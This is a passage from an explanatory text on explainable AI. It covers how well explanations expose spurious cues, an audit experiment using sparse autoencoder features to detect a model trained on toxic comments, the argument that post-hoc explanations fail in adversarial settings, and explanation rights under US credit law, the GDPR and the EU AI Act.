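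An explanation might reveal a cue to a developer who already suspects it, because she can add the tag to an image and check whether the heatmap highlights it. The researchers were more interested in a developer who doesn't know what to look for. She will mostly inspect images without the tag, so they compared the faulty network's explanations for those images with a healthy network's. If the two look alike, she has no reason to suspect a fault. They also checked for false alarms by showing a healthy network an image with the tag. If the heatmap highlights the tag anyway, she would wrongly suspect a network that ignores it.

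None of the three kinds of explanation reliably revealed an unknown cue. They did worst on cues such as a blurred background, which has no single spot to highlight. Feature attributions also gave false alarms. This limits what we can conclude from LIME's success with the messages about religion, where the misleading words were easy to see and obviously irrelevant.

A wrong lead does less harm here than in a hospital, because the developer can test it by removing the tag and running the network again. An explanation that appears to show no fault is more dangerous, because it can end her search too early. She can use an explanation to decide what to test first even if she isn't sure it is faithful to the model, but she needs a true statement about the model before she concludes that it does or doesn't have a fault.

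Guo and colleagues measured how much explanations could help with a different kind of audit. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. In each trial, an auditor saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to say whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. In some trials, the auditor also saw descriptions of one to five patterns in the model's internal activity. The researchers found these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into patterns that people may be able to interpret.

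Giving the auditor one or two patterns made no detectable difference to its accuracy. Three patterns raised accuracy by two percentage points, four patterns by three points, and five patterns by four points. An ideal reasoner would have achieved almost all of its gain with the first three patterns, so the auditor used the information poorly. The auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the patterns. Unlike the developer in the spurious-cue experiments, it knew which fault to look for. The result shows how to measure an explanation's value in an audit, but a four-point gain for a simulated auditor is weak evidence of how much human auditors would gain.

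### Contesting a decision

When the bank refuses a loan, it and the applicant want different things from the explanation. She wants to find a mistake or a reason to object, while the bank wants her to accept the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations can't serve her in this situation. Their argument has four steps:

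1. The provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests.
2. A complicated model allows many different post-hoc explanations of the same decision, depending on the method and its settings.
3. No accepted standard picks out one of them as correct.
4. The provider can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and the recipient can't show that the choice was wrong.

The bank doesn't have to lie. Suppose its model adds five percentage points of risk for each late payment and eight for living in a certain district, and the applicant has three late payments and lives in that district. For a model that adds its features like this, SHAP with background rows multiplies each feature's effect by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average. The bank can compare her with other applicants at her branch or with applicants nationwide.

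| Comparison group | Average late payments | Share living in the district | Late payments | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at her branch | 1 | 90% | 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 | 8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 |
| Applicants nationwide | 2 | 5% | 5 × (3 − 2) = 5 | 8 × (1 − 0.05) = 7.6 |

With the first group, the explanation is almost entirely about her late payments, but with the second, the main reason is where she lives, which she might challenge as discrimination. Both explanations are true of the model. If the bank reports only the first, the applicant gets a faithful explanation but doesn't learn of her best objection. For this purpose, an explanation has to be true, but that isn't enough, because somebody also has to control which truths the bank can leave out.

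The argument is strongest when the recipient has only the explanation. A court or regulator that can run the model can change her district and see what happens to her risk. It then learns more from the test than from the bank's explanation, which supports Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that the law can often achieve its aims better by other means. A law could also fix the explanation method and the comparison group in advance. That would stop a bank from choosing an explanation case by case, though it might still design its model to look good under the required method.

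A readable model removes much, but not all, of the bank's freedom. The applicant could see the eight points for her district, but the bank may have picked that model from several equally accurate ones with different reasons, as the discussion of Rashomon sets showed.

### What the law requires

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific, principal reasons, and can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation requires these reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But it lets the lender find the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. As the district example shows, a choice of this kind can change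 which reason comes first.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result.

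The court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A plausible but unfaithful explanation wouldn't meet this standard. She also had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula wouldn't meet it either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

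The court also ruled that if a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, since someone outside the company can check what it left out. But few people will go to court over a small contract, and most will see only the explanation the company chose. A bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that fewer late payments would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different address would have too.

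Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also covers decisions a loan officer makes with the AI's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The wording doesn't require explaining how the model works internally, so a bank might try to comply by describing how the officer used the score without saying what produced it.

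Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the Act's main duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so lawyers could argue that the right to explanation already applies. But that right depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, and a refused applicant can't safely count on it before December 2027.

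The same explanation may serve several of these purposes. A hospital might adopt a heatmap because a trial showed that it helped radiologists find lesions, and that would be reason enough to keep using it. If a patient later complains about a missed cancer, the hospital might present the heatmap as evidence of why the AI called her X-ray healthy, but the trial didn't test whether the heatmap shows that. To answer her, or to decide whether the AI needs repair, the hospital has to find out what the AI responded to.
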